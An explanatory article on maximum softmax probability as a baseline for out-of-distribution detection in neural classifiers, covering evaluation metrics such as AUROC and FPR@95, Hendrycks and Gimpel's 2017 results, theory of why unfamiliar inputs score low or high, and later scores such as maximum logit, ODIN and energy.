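# Maximum softmax probability as a baseline for out-of-distribution detection

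## What out-of-distribution detection is and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs, now nearly always neural networks, that learn from labeled photographs to sort new ones into a fixed list of classes. Images like those in the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and OOD images usually differ from them by showing something outside the list of classes.

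The need for detection comes from the form of the classifier's output. For each image the network computes one raw score per class, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and a photograph produces a logit of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 95% for cat and 5% for dog. The two probabilities sum to one for any picture, leaving none for "neither", so the classifier labels even a photograph of an airplane as a cat or a dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and adds that the wrong label may come with high confidence, because the airplane may happen to contain features that distinguish cats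 from dogs.

Safety researchers took up the problem because a model's output doesn't show when it has made such an error. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) devotes a section to models that meet data unlike their training data. For example, a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its mistakes. A medical classifier may give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that the case isn't passed to a human. Safety checks that rely on learned models, such as a visual check that a route is clear, can also fail silently. The paper therefore calls for ways to tell when a model is performing badly, and OOD detection is one attempt to do this. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, cite this concern and propose using the maximum softmax probability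 (MSP), the highest of the class probabilities, as the warning signal. Their paper appeared at a conference in 2017 and is cited under either year.

### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a score, computed for each image, and a threshold. *In or Out?* (2023), a study of how researchers test detectors on large image collections, gives the usual rule that the detector accepts the image $x$ if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and rejects it as OOD if $S(x) < \tau$. The cat photograph above has an MSP of 0.95, so the detector accepts it at a threshold of 0.90 but rejects it at 0.97. Some papers reverse the score's sign, so that a high score marks an unfamiliar image, which changes only the direction of the inequality. What should happen after a rejection depends on the application. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car,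 where the system would issue an alert and hand control to the driver.

Post-hoc detectors, such as the MSP, compute their score from an existing classifier. They require no retraining, which can be prohibitively expensive in a production system, and they don't change the classifier's predictions on familiar images. Other methods change the training. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich continue training a finished classifier on an extra collection of images from outside its classes, pushing it toward equal probabilities for all classes on those images. The final score may still be the MSP, but it comes from a different network. Comparing a post-hoc detector with a training method therefore partly means comparing two classifiers, one of which may have been trained on more data.

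### Neighboring tasks

OOD detection means identifying inputs that come from outside the training distribution, while failure detection means identifying inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as two related problems and tested the MSP on both, but much of the later work studied them separately. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, illustrate the difference with a classifier that sorts apes from bears. If it labels an ordinary photograph of an ape "bear", the prediction is a failure even though the photograph is in-distribution. A photograph of a meerkat is OOD, and any prediction for it is also a failure because both available labels are wrong.

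OOD detection and failure detection both aim to reject inputs from new classes, but they differ on ID images that the classifier gets wrong. The usual OOD protocol treats every ID image as one to accept, so a detector loses credit for giving a misclassified one a low score. A user who wants to be warned of wrong answers would want that low score rewarded. Jaeger and colleagues object that most OOD papers give detecting classifier failures as their purpose and then test something else. Their preferred measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the error rate on accepted inputs over all thresholds.

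Open-set recognition is much closer to OOD detection. It requires a classifier to label the known classes correctly and to detect inputs from unknown ones, which is also the standard aim of OOD detection in image classification. The two differ mostly in how researchers build the tests. For open-set recognition, they split one dataset by class, for example by training on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and testing whether the detector rejects a 7. For OOD detection, they use one whole dataset as ID and other datasets as OOD. Yang, Zhou and colleagues add in their survey that additional training data is discouraged in open-set recognition, which rules out methods like Outlier Exposure. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that these fields developed separately despite their shared concepts, so researchers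 in each learned little from the others.

### Kinds of shift, and the datasets that stand for them

An image can be unfamiliar in two ways. Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, such as an airplane shown to a cat–dog classifier. Covariate shift is a change in how familiar classes look. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still recognize as a dog. In most image classification, a detector that rejects this photograph has made a mistake, and mainstream OOD detection means detecting semantic shift. In medical imaging, however, a cautious designer may want the model to refuse anything that departs from the training data, including blurry images. Yang, Zhou and colleagues cover both cases by describing the target as inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", so the boundary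 depends partly on what the designer intends.

The distinction matters for measurement because covariate shift is often easier to detect than a change of class. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) separates the two in an experiment on images of objects in several styles, with the classes split into groups A and B. Photographs of group A are ID. Photographs of group B differ from them only in class, sketches of group A only in style, and sketches of group B in both. Sketches of group B were the easiest to detect, followed by sketches of group A and then photographs of group B. A high score on a test set that changes both class and style is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognizes new classes, since it may be detecting only the style.

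Four datasets recur in these tests:

- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color photographs, 32 by 32 pixels in size, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size in 100 different classes, some of them close relatives of CIFAR-10's, such as "pickup truck".
- SVHN consists of equally small street-view images of house numbers, with one class per digit and, in the split that *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses, 73,257 images for training and 26,032 for testing.
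- ImageNet-1K is far larger, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Each dataset can serve as ID data in one test, and the CIFAR sets and SVHN can also serve as OOD data in another. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 counts as OOD, although "truck" would be a sensible label for it.

Researchers sort OOD datasets by their distance from the ID data. For the ape–bear classifier, the meerkat is near-OOD and a house number is far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that runs many detectors under one protocol, defines near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. In its successor, OpenOOD v1.5, the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), and the far-OOD sets are SVHN, handwritten digits, textures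 and scenes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses exactly these groups.

The definition is hard to apply to ImageNet-1K because it is difficult to say what resembles a thousand diverse classes. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so near-OOD is harder than far-OOD on ImageNet largely by construction. The groups can also change between versions of the benchmark. iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, was not in the far-OOD group for ImageNet in 2022 but was added to it in 2023. Jaeger and colleagues find the word "near" misleading because images of a known class in a slightly changed style are even nearer, and OOD tests usually leave them out.

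### AUROC

The standard measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random ID image gets a higher familiarity score than a random OOD image, with ties counted as half.

For example, if four ID images have scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD images have scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, there are twelve pairs of one ID image and one OOD image. The ID scores 0.99 and 0.95 each exceed all three OOD scores, 0.80 exceeds two, and 0.60 exceeds one. The ID image scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

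A detector that assigns scores at random gets an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable and imprecise, on which 90% and above is excellent, 80% to 90% is good and 70% to 80% is fair. They also noted that the AUROC is the same whichever group is called positive. If the OOD images become the positives and every score changes sign, the same nine pairs are still in the right order.

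AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all seven scores in the example would leave it at 75%, and so would moving the lowest OOD score from 0.55 to 0.01. This makes detectors with quite different score scales comparable, and nobody has to choose a threshold first. But AUROC doesn't show how far apart the ID and OOD scores are, which a user needs to know. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) simulated nine detectors in three groups, with nearly the same AUROC within each group. Some detectors kept ID and OOD scores far apart, while others put them so close together that a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors, even with a perfect AUROC.

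### FPR@95 and its two meanings

FPR@95 is a detector's false positive rate at the threshold where its true positive rate is 95%, so lower is better. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on which group is treated as positive.

FPR@95 depends on whether ID or OOD images are treated as the positives. If ID images are the positives, the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD images it also accepts. The example above has only four ID images, so reaching 95% means accepting all four. This puts the threshold at 0.60, and the detector also accepts the OOD images at 0.90 and 0.70, which is two of three, or 67%. If OOD images are the positives, the threshold is set so that the detector rejects 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of ID images it also rejects. To reject all three OOD images, the detector must reject everything up to 0.90, including the ID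 images at 0.80 and 0.60, which is two of four, or 50%. The AUROC is 75% in both cases.

Both definitions of the positive class are in regular use. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, counts ID images as positive, while the Outlier Exposure paper counts OOD images as positive. OpenOOD treated ID as positive in 2022 but switched to OOD in version 1.5. Papers also disagree about which definition Hendrycks and Gimpel used. Zhang and colleagues cite them for treating OOD as positive, whereas Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the same paper among those that treat ID as positive. That paper does not report FPR@95, and it reports its other class-dependent measure both ways. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers citing one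 another switch between the two definitions without saying so. FPR@95 values from different papers are comparable only if the papers define the positive class in the same way.

Treating ID as the positive class is also more practical, because the threshold then depends only on ID data, which a developer has. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold depends on the OOD test set and has to be reset for each one, which is impossible in a deployed system.

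A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many OOD images at a given threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues applied ODIN to a CIFAR-10 classifier, with the threshold set to reject 5% of CIFAR-10 images. Against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the AUROC was 89.9%, on the edge of "excellent" on the rough scale, but the detector accepted 51% of the house numbers as familiar. It accepted 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet. If one image in a hundred were a house number and the rest came from CIFAR-10, then among 10,000 images the detector would catch 49 of the 100 house numbers and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. The AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD images are. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does. Precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct, and recall is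 the fraction of OOD images caught.

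## How the maximum softmax probability works and what the 2017 paper showed

For an image $x$ and a classifier with $K$ classes, the formula for the MSP is:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k = \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the MSP is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. The MSP is lowest, at $1/K$, when all the logits are equal.

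Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{z_{\max}}$ gives a more revealing form:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \max} e^{-(z_{\max} - z_j)}}$$

The MSP depends only on the gaps between the highest logit and the others. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 have the same gaps as 4, 1 and 0, so both sets give an MSP of 0.94. Some later scores, such as the maximum logit, keep the overall level that the softmax discards. Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the MSP because it changes the gaps. Halving 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 0.5 and 0 lowers the MSP to 0.74, and doubling them to 8, 2 and 0 raises it to 0.997.

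The idea of distrusting a low top probability is much older than 2017. Chow's rule, from 1970, rejects an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold that depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that the rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are only estimates from data, as a neural network's are. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) tried a softmax threshold on unknown classes. They gave an ImageNet classifier 80,000 images, including 15,000 from classes it had never learned and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look like nothing recognizable but receive high probabilities. Adding the threshold let the network handle about 6,400 more images correctly. Their own method, which adds an explicit probability for "unknown", handled another 3,450 correctly, and they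 called thresholding a relatively weak tool. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), published the same year as Hendrycks and Gimpel's conference paper, used the same score, under the name "softmax response", to reject likely errors.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested an existing score on a wide range of tasks, proposed standard ways to evaluate it, and offered the results as a baseline for others to beat.

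### A poor measure of confidence that still ranks inputs

The central distinction in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper is between reading the MSP as a degree of confidence and using it to rank inputs. The MSP is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the mean MSP was 91%. A CIFAR-100 classifier gave noise a mean MSP of 77%, when equal probabilities for its 100 classes would have meant 1%. They attribute the problem to the exponential function in the softmax. Small increases in a logit can change the probabilities a great deal, so the softmax rarely spreads them evenly, even for noise.

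Yet the MSP separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits score even higher than the noise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured a mean MSP of 99.1% on real digits with a different MNIST network. If digits typically score about 0.99, then 0.91 is a low score. A user therefore has to choose the threshold from the scores of familiar images rather than take the probability at face value.

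### Results on images, text and speech

For error detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel compared the MSPs of correctly and wrongly classified test examples. The AUROC fell as the task got harder, from 97% on MNIST to 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The classifiers' error rates on these datasets were 1.7%, 5% and 21%. In text, the AUROC was 82% for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and 89% to 91% for classifiers that sort articles by subject. For programs that tag parts of speech, it was 96% on newspaper text and 89% on tweets.

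However, errors are rare, so many predictions flagged as errors would still be correct. On CIFAR-10, the AUPR for detecting errors was 43%, compared with 5% for random scores.

For OOD detection, they kept each classifier's ordinary test set as the familiar data and added unfamiliar data from other sources. The table shows some of their results, including each classifier's mean MSP on the unfamiliar data.

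| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Mean MSP on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
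| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| 40 news subjects | 12 other news subjects | 95% | 47% |
| Newswire | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |
| English speech | The same with street noise | 100% | 52% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

Most of the image tests are easy in that the unfamiliar data look nothing like the training data. The newsgroup and news-subject tests are closer to the problem of recognizing new classes, because in each the researchers trained on some subjects from a single collection and withheld others. Results on these two tests range from 75% to 95%.

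The weakest result, 61%, came from running the newswire tagger on weblogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and that the detector had to judge single words. It's also debatable whether this counts as a failure, since the shift is only covariate and weblogs use the same parts of speech as newspapers.

In the speech tests, the recognizer converted audio into a sequence of speech sounds, but at most moments it gave a high probability to a "blank" symbol. Hendrycks and Gimpel removed the blank's logit before applying the softmax, since otherwise nearly every moment would have had a high maximum probability. They then mixed the recordings with background noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains. People could still hear the speech clearly, but the recognizer's errors more than doubled. The AUROC was between 98% and 100%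 for every kind of noise.

### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a rival to their own baseline, the abnormality module, to show that there was room for improvement. It works from the quality of a reconstruction, and they trained it as follows:

1. They attached a decoder to the classifier. The decoder is a second set of layers that tries to rebuild the input from the classifier's internal representation. They trained the classifier and decoder together on familiar data.
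2. They froze these layers, so that later training could not change them.
3. They made distorted copies of the training examples.
4. They trained some new layers to tell the clean examples from the distorted copies, using the squared differences between each input and its reconstruction. The output of these layers is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how normal the input is.

On speech, the module raised the average AUROC over nine test sets from 80% to 97%. The largest gain was on car noise, from 70% to 98%, and the AUROC on Chinese speech rose from 79% to 90%. The distorted training examples contained artificial noise (white, pink and brown), while the test noises were recordings of real places, so the module generalized to kinds of noise it was not trained on. On MNIST, where the distorted training examples were blurred, rotated or noisy digits, the average rose from 93% to 100%.

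But the comparison favors the module, because only the module was trained on examples of abnormal inputs. The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the reconstruction and how much from the extra examples. The module had also been trained on digits distorted with Gaussian noise, and one of the five MNIST test sets was Gaussian noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave results for the module on speech and MNIST, and said it outperforms the baseline on some tasks but not all.

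In this speech experiment, the MSP's AUROC against airport noise was only 75%, compared with 99% for the first recognizer. The difference arose because Hendrycks and Gimpel used a simpler network here, and background noise barely changed its error rate, which was 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech. When a change in the input leaves the predictions almost intact, there is little reason for the MSP to fall. The module can still detect the change because it uses the input as well as the prediction.

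### Advice to later researchers

At the end of the paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel asked researchers trying to beat the baseline to test their detectors on a variety of tasks and network designs, and suggested MNIST, CIFAR, film reviews and tweets as a basic set. They warned that results from vision alone may not transfer to other kinds of data. They also asked researchers to report the underlying classifier's accuracy, since a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect precision-recall score for error detection.

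They thought researchers should compute the MSP from their own classifier and compare a new detector with that. They saw no need for others to reuse their exact datasets and networks, or to compare against the numbers in their paper. The baseline's two AUROCs for airport noise were 99% and 75%, so a new detector with an AUROC of 90% could look much worse or much better than the baseline, depending on which result was used.

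### Why unfamiliar inputs tend to score low

The usual explanation of the MSP's success relies on decision boundaries, which are the points where two classes tie for the highest logit. The MSP can't exceed 0.5 there, because the two classes have equal probabilities and all the class probabilities sum to one.

The geometry is simplest in the network's last layer before the logits. This layer describes each image by a list of numbers, called features, and each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The boundary between two classes $a$ and $b$ is then flat, and the distance from an image's features to it is

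$$D = \frac{|z_a - z_b|}{\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert}$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the two classes' weights. For any given pair of classes, a small distance therefore means a small gap between the logits, and small gaps mean a low MSP. The MSP detects unfamiliar images to the extent that their features land nearer to a boundary than those of familiar images.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, used this formula to compare how far the features of CIFAR-10 images and SVHN house numbers lie from the decision boundaries of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The CIFAR-10 features lay farther away on average, though the two groups overlapped. In both groups, the distances grew as features moved away from the average of the training data, so an unfamiliar image with unusually large features can lie as far from the boundaries as an ordinary familiar image.

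Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give two reasons why unfamiliar images end up near boundaries. One is that training pushes the classes into tight, well-separated clusters, which leaves a large region of low probability between them. To test this, they fixed the last layer's weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three classes of MNIST digits. All the networks were about 99.5% accurate, but they differed greatly in how well they detected images of clothing. Only the arrangement that spread the classes evenly and the one the network learned itself worked well.

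Their other reason is that a deep network acts as a filter for the patterns that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these patterns, or contains them in odd combinations, so its features are weaker and its logits are closer together. Closer logits lower the MSP, as in the earlier example, where halving the logits reduced it from 0.94 to 0.74. Pearce and colleagues tested this idea by giving a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white images, each 9 by 9 pixels. The images with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognizable features of digits.

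### Why some unfamiliar inputs score high

An unfamiliar input can land far from every boundary, in which case its MSP is high. Hein and colleagues proved that such inputs exist in almost every direction for a large class of networks, those that use the ReLU. This very common function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the scaled image eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

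$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

where $s_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest $s_k$ pulls ahead of the others, its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the MSP approaches 1. The proof needs only a mild condition, that no two classes have the same linear function in a region. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common way to soften overconfident probabilities, doesn't help, since the gaps still grow without limit.

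Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until the MSP reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Real images have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But when the researchers forced the scaled images back into the permitted range of pixel values, at least 98.7% still had an MSP above 95% on every dataset. They also searched around noise images for variants with the highest possible MSP. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave these variants a mean MSP of 100%. Nearly all the real photographs scored lower, so the AUROC was 3.5%, far worse than chance.

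Extra training can remove this weakness. Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 classifier to give low probabilities on noise and on the worst variants near it, which raised the AUROC on such variants to 100%. However, the training did not help with CIFAR-100's photographs of new objects, where the AUROC stayed at about 85%.

Other researchers have looked for ways to change the network so that extreme confidence is no longer guaranteed. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) replaced the last layer's fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights and averaged the resulting predictions. As the input grows, so does the uncertainty about the logit, and the confidence levels off below 100%. They proved this for two classes and found similar behavior in experiments with more classes.

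In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalization, a common step that rescales a layer's values to a standard size, keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Their main analysis concerns networks that predict a single number. For a classifier, bounded logits would not ensure a low MSP, since even logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an MSP of 0.94. Ziomek and colleagues also note that the GELU, a smoother alternative to the ReLU, behaves much like it for large inputs. This is relevant to the 2017 paper because Hendrycks and Gimpel used the GELU in their image classifiers, so Hein and colleagues' theorem does not strictly cover them.

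Pearce and colleagues doubt that extreme inputs explain most failures on ordinary tests. Brightening a digit is an odd way to produce an unfamiliar image, and it's unclear whether a detector should reject the result. To estimate the causes of failure, they trained classifiers on five small image datasets and tested each against the other four. The MSP's average AUROC was 87.7%, and entropy, a similar score that uses all the probabilities, reached 88.4%. A third score, which flags any features outside the training clusters, including those far from every boundary, reached 92.6%. They therefore attributed 4.2 points of entropy's shortfall to confident extrapolation and to familiar images that are themselves ambiguous.

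They attributed the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have nearly the same features. This estimate assumes that their cluster model describes the training features well. The balance also varied by dataset, with overlap accounting for 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 and only 1.5 for a dataset of clothing images. As a simple example, Li and colleagues describe a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its training did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. No score that relies on these features alone can fully separate the two animals.

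The MSP can also be low for in-distribution images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, so a classifier reasonably divides its probability among those labels. Li and colleagues tested whether the MSP and similar scores could distinguish such photographs from images of classes outside ImageNet-1K, and found an AUROC of only about 60%. They argue that these scores measure uncertainty about which label to assign, not whether the image belongs to the training distribution. Even so, they describe the MSP as highly competitive with later methods.

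## The scores proposed to replace it

Most researchers who tried to beat the MSP kept its form, a score compared with a threshold, and changed how the score is computed. Some compute a different summary of the logits. Others use the features from the layer before the logits and measure how far an image lies from the training data. A third group edits the features before computing the logits, and a fourth changes how the classifier is trained.

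The gains below are those reported at the time, mostly in the papers that proposed the methods, whose authors chose their own classifiers, test sets and settings. Many of the gains shrank when other researchers ran the methods under a common protocol. All the FPR@95 figures treat ID images as the positives.

### What the softmax discards

Taking the logarithm of the MSP doesn't change how it ranks images, and it splits the score into two parts:

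$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = \log \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}} = z_{\max} - \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The logarithm of the MSP is the maximum logit, $z_{\max}$, minus the log-sum-exp of the logits, a smooth version of the maximum that lies between $z_{\max}$ and $z_{\max} + \log K$ for $K$ classes. Raising both terms by the same amount therefore leaves the MSP unchanged. Each term has also become a detection score of its own, the log-sum-exp under the name "energy".

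| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 |
| 8, 5, 4 | 0.94 | 8 | 8.07 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 0.50 | 6 | 6.69 |

The first two images have the same MSP because the gaps between their logits are the same, but the second counts as more familiar under the maximum logit and log-sum-exp. The first image, (4, 1, 0), counts as more familiar than the third, (6, 6, 0), under the MSP but less familiar under the other two scores.

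### Maximum logit and the problem of similar classes

Whether (6, 6, 0) should count as familiar depends on the classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues argue in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) that the MSP suffers when many classes look alike. Suppose the three classes are husky, malamute and teapot. A photograph of a husky may produce high logits for both dog breeds because the classifier detects a sled dog but can't distinguish the breed. The MSP then falls to 0.50, so the detector may reject an ordinary ID image, even though the maximum logit stays high. Datasets such as ImageNet-1K contain many lookalike classes, whereas CIFAR-10's ten classes are fairly distinct.

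The same logits could also come from an unfamiliar animal that shares features with both breeds, in which case the low MSP would correctly flag the image as OOD. The argument therefore depends on the empirical premise that strong ties between classes occur more often in ID images than in OOD ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that the number of classes doesn't affect the maximum logit. It does affect the MSP. A top logit of 4 gives an MSP of 0.96 when there are two other logits, both zero, and 0.05 when there are 999 other logits, all zero. But if every image had 999 other logits at zero, the MSP would still rank the images by their top logit. A large number of classes harms the ranking only when some images have more logits close to the top one than other images do.

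The maximum logit takes no more computation than the MSP and has no settings to tune. With a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365, it raised the mean AUROC over five test sets from 76.0% to 85.8%. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark, the MSP scored 90.08% and the maximum logit 90.22%. This contrast fits the argument about similar classes, but the results on individual Places365 test sets fit it less well. The largest gains came on computer-generated blobs (72% to 98%) and textures (65% to 79%). On scenes from 69 classes missing from Places365, the test closest to recognizing a new class, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

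The maximum logit has a clearer advantage when an image can have several labels, such as "person" and "bicycle". A classifier for such images scores each label separately, so its probabilities needn't sum to one. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to the logits of one of these classifiers, the AUROC was 19.6% lower than with the maximum logit.

Later researchers have tried to use more of the logits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines the maximum logit with some of the next highest ones, choosing how many for each model. They reported an FPR@95 on ImageNet-1K 6.73% lower than with the maximum logit alone.

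### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

Salehi and colleagues point out that OOD detection needs a much higher temperature than softening overconfident probabilities does. ODIN, Liang and colleagues' detector, uses temperatures as high as 1,000. This brings all the probabilities close to $1/K$, but the small differences between them can still be used to rank the images.

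At such temperatures the MSP ranks images almost exactly by the average gap between the top logit and the others. For the logits (4, 1, 0) the gaps are 3 and 4, averaging 3.5. For (8, 8, 0) they are 0 and 8, averaging 4. At $T = 1$ the MSPs are 0.94 and 0.50, so (4, 1, 0) ranks as more familiar. At $T = 1{,}000$ they are 0.3341 and 0.3342, so the order reverses.

Liang and colleagues explain why the average gap may be a better guide. A CIFAR-10 classifier gives a photograph of a dog a high logit for "dog", a fairly high one for "cat" and much lower ones for "car" and "truck". At $T = 1$ the score depends mostly on the gap between "dog" and "cat", and the logits for "car" and "truck" hardly affect it. A high temperature gives these lower logits more weight. In their tests, familiar images had larger average gaps than unfamiliar ones, and raising the temperature beyond about 100 made little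 further difference. The argument for the maximum logit is similar, since both methods reduce the penalty when one other class has a logit close to the highest.

ODIN's other component is a small change to the image itself:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x; T)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows how the top probability responds to each pixel value. ODIN moves every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this probability, then runs the changed image through the network to get a new MSP. Adversarial attacks use similar steps in the opposite direction to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The change raises the log-probability by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, even among images that start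 with the same MSP, so the change widens the gap in MSP between familiar and unfamiliar images. ODIN needs a gradient calculation and a second run of the network for every image.

With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped Tiny ImageNet images, ODIN cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. The gain was smaller with a Wide ResNet on the same test, where FPR@95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4% and AUROC rose from 92.9% to 94.2%. ODIN barely helped when Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used the other 20 as OOD, with FPR@95 falling from 84.1% to 81.1% and AUROC rising from 76.6% to 77.8%. In the main tests, they chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ for each OOD dataset using 1,000 of its own images, which a deployed detector would not have.

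### Energy and GEN

The energy score is the log-sum-exp with its sign reversed:

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

Low energy indicates a familiar image. In this notation, the earlier identity becomes $\log \text{MSP} = z_{\max} + E$. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) use this identity in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* to argue that the MSP loses part of the signal, because familiar images tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, which partly cancel when added.

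They also offer a deeper justification. In an energy-based model, the probability density of an input is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, so inputs with low energy are common ones. They argue that ordinary classifier training pushes down the energy of the training images, which would make energy a stand-in for how common an image is. But the training loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y - E(x)$$

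and adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (8, 5, 4) give the same loss, although their energies are −4.07 and −8.07. The loss therefore doesn't directly reward low energy, and nothing in it guarantees that energy tracks density. A more modest reason to expect the score to work is Pearce and colleagues' argument that unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features.

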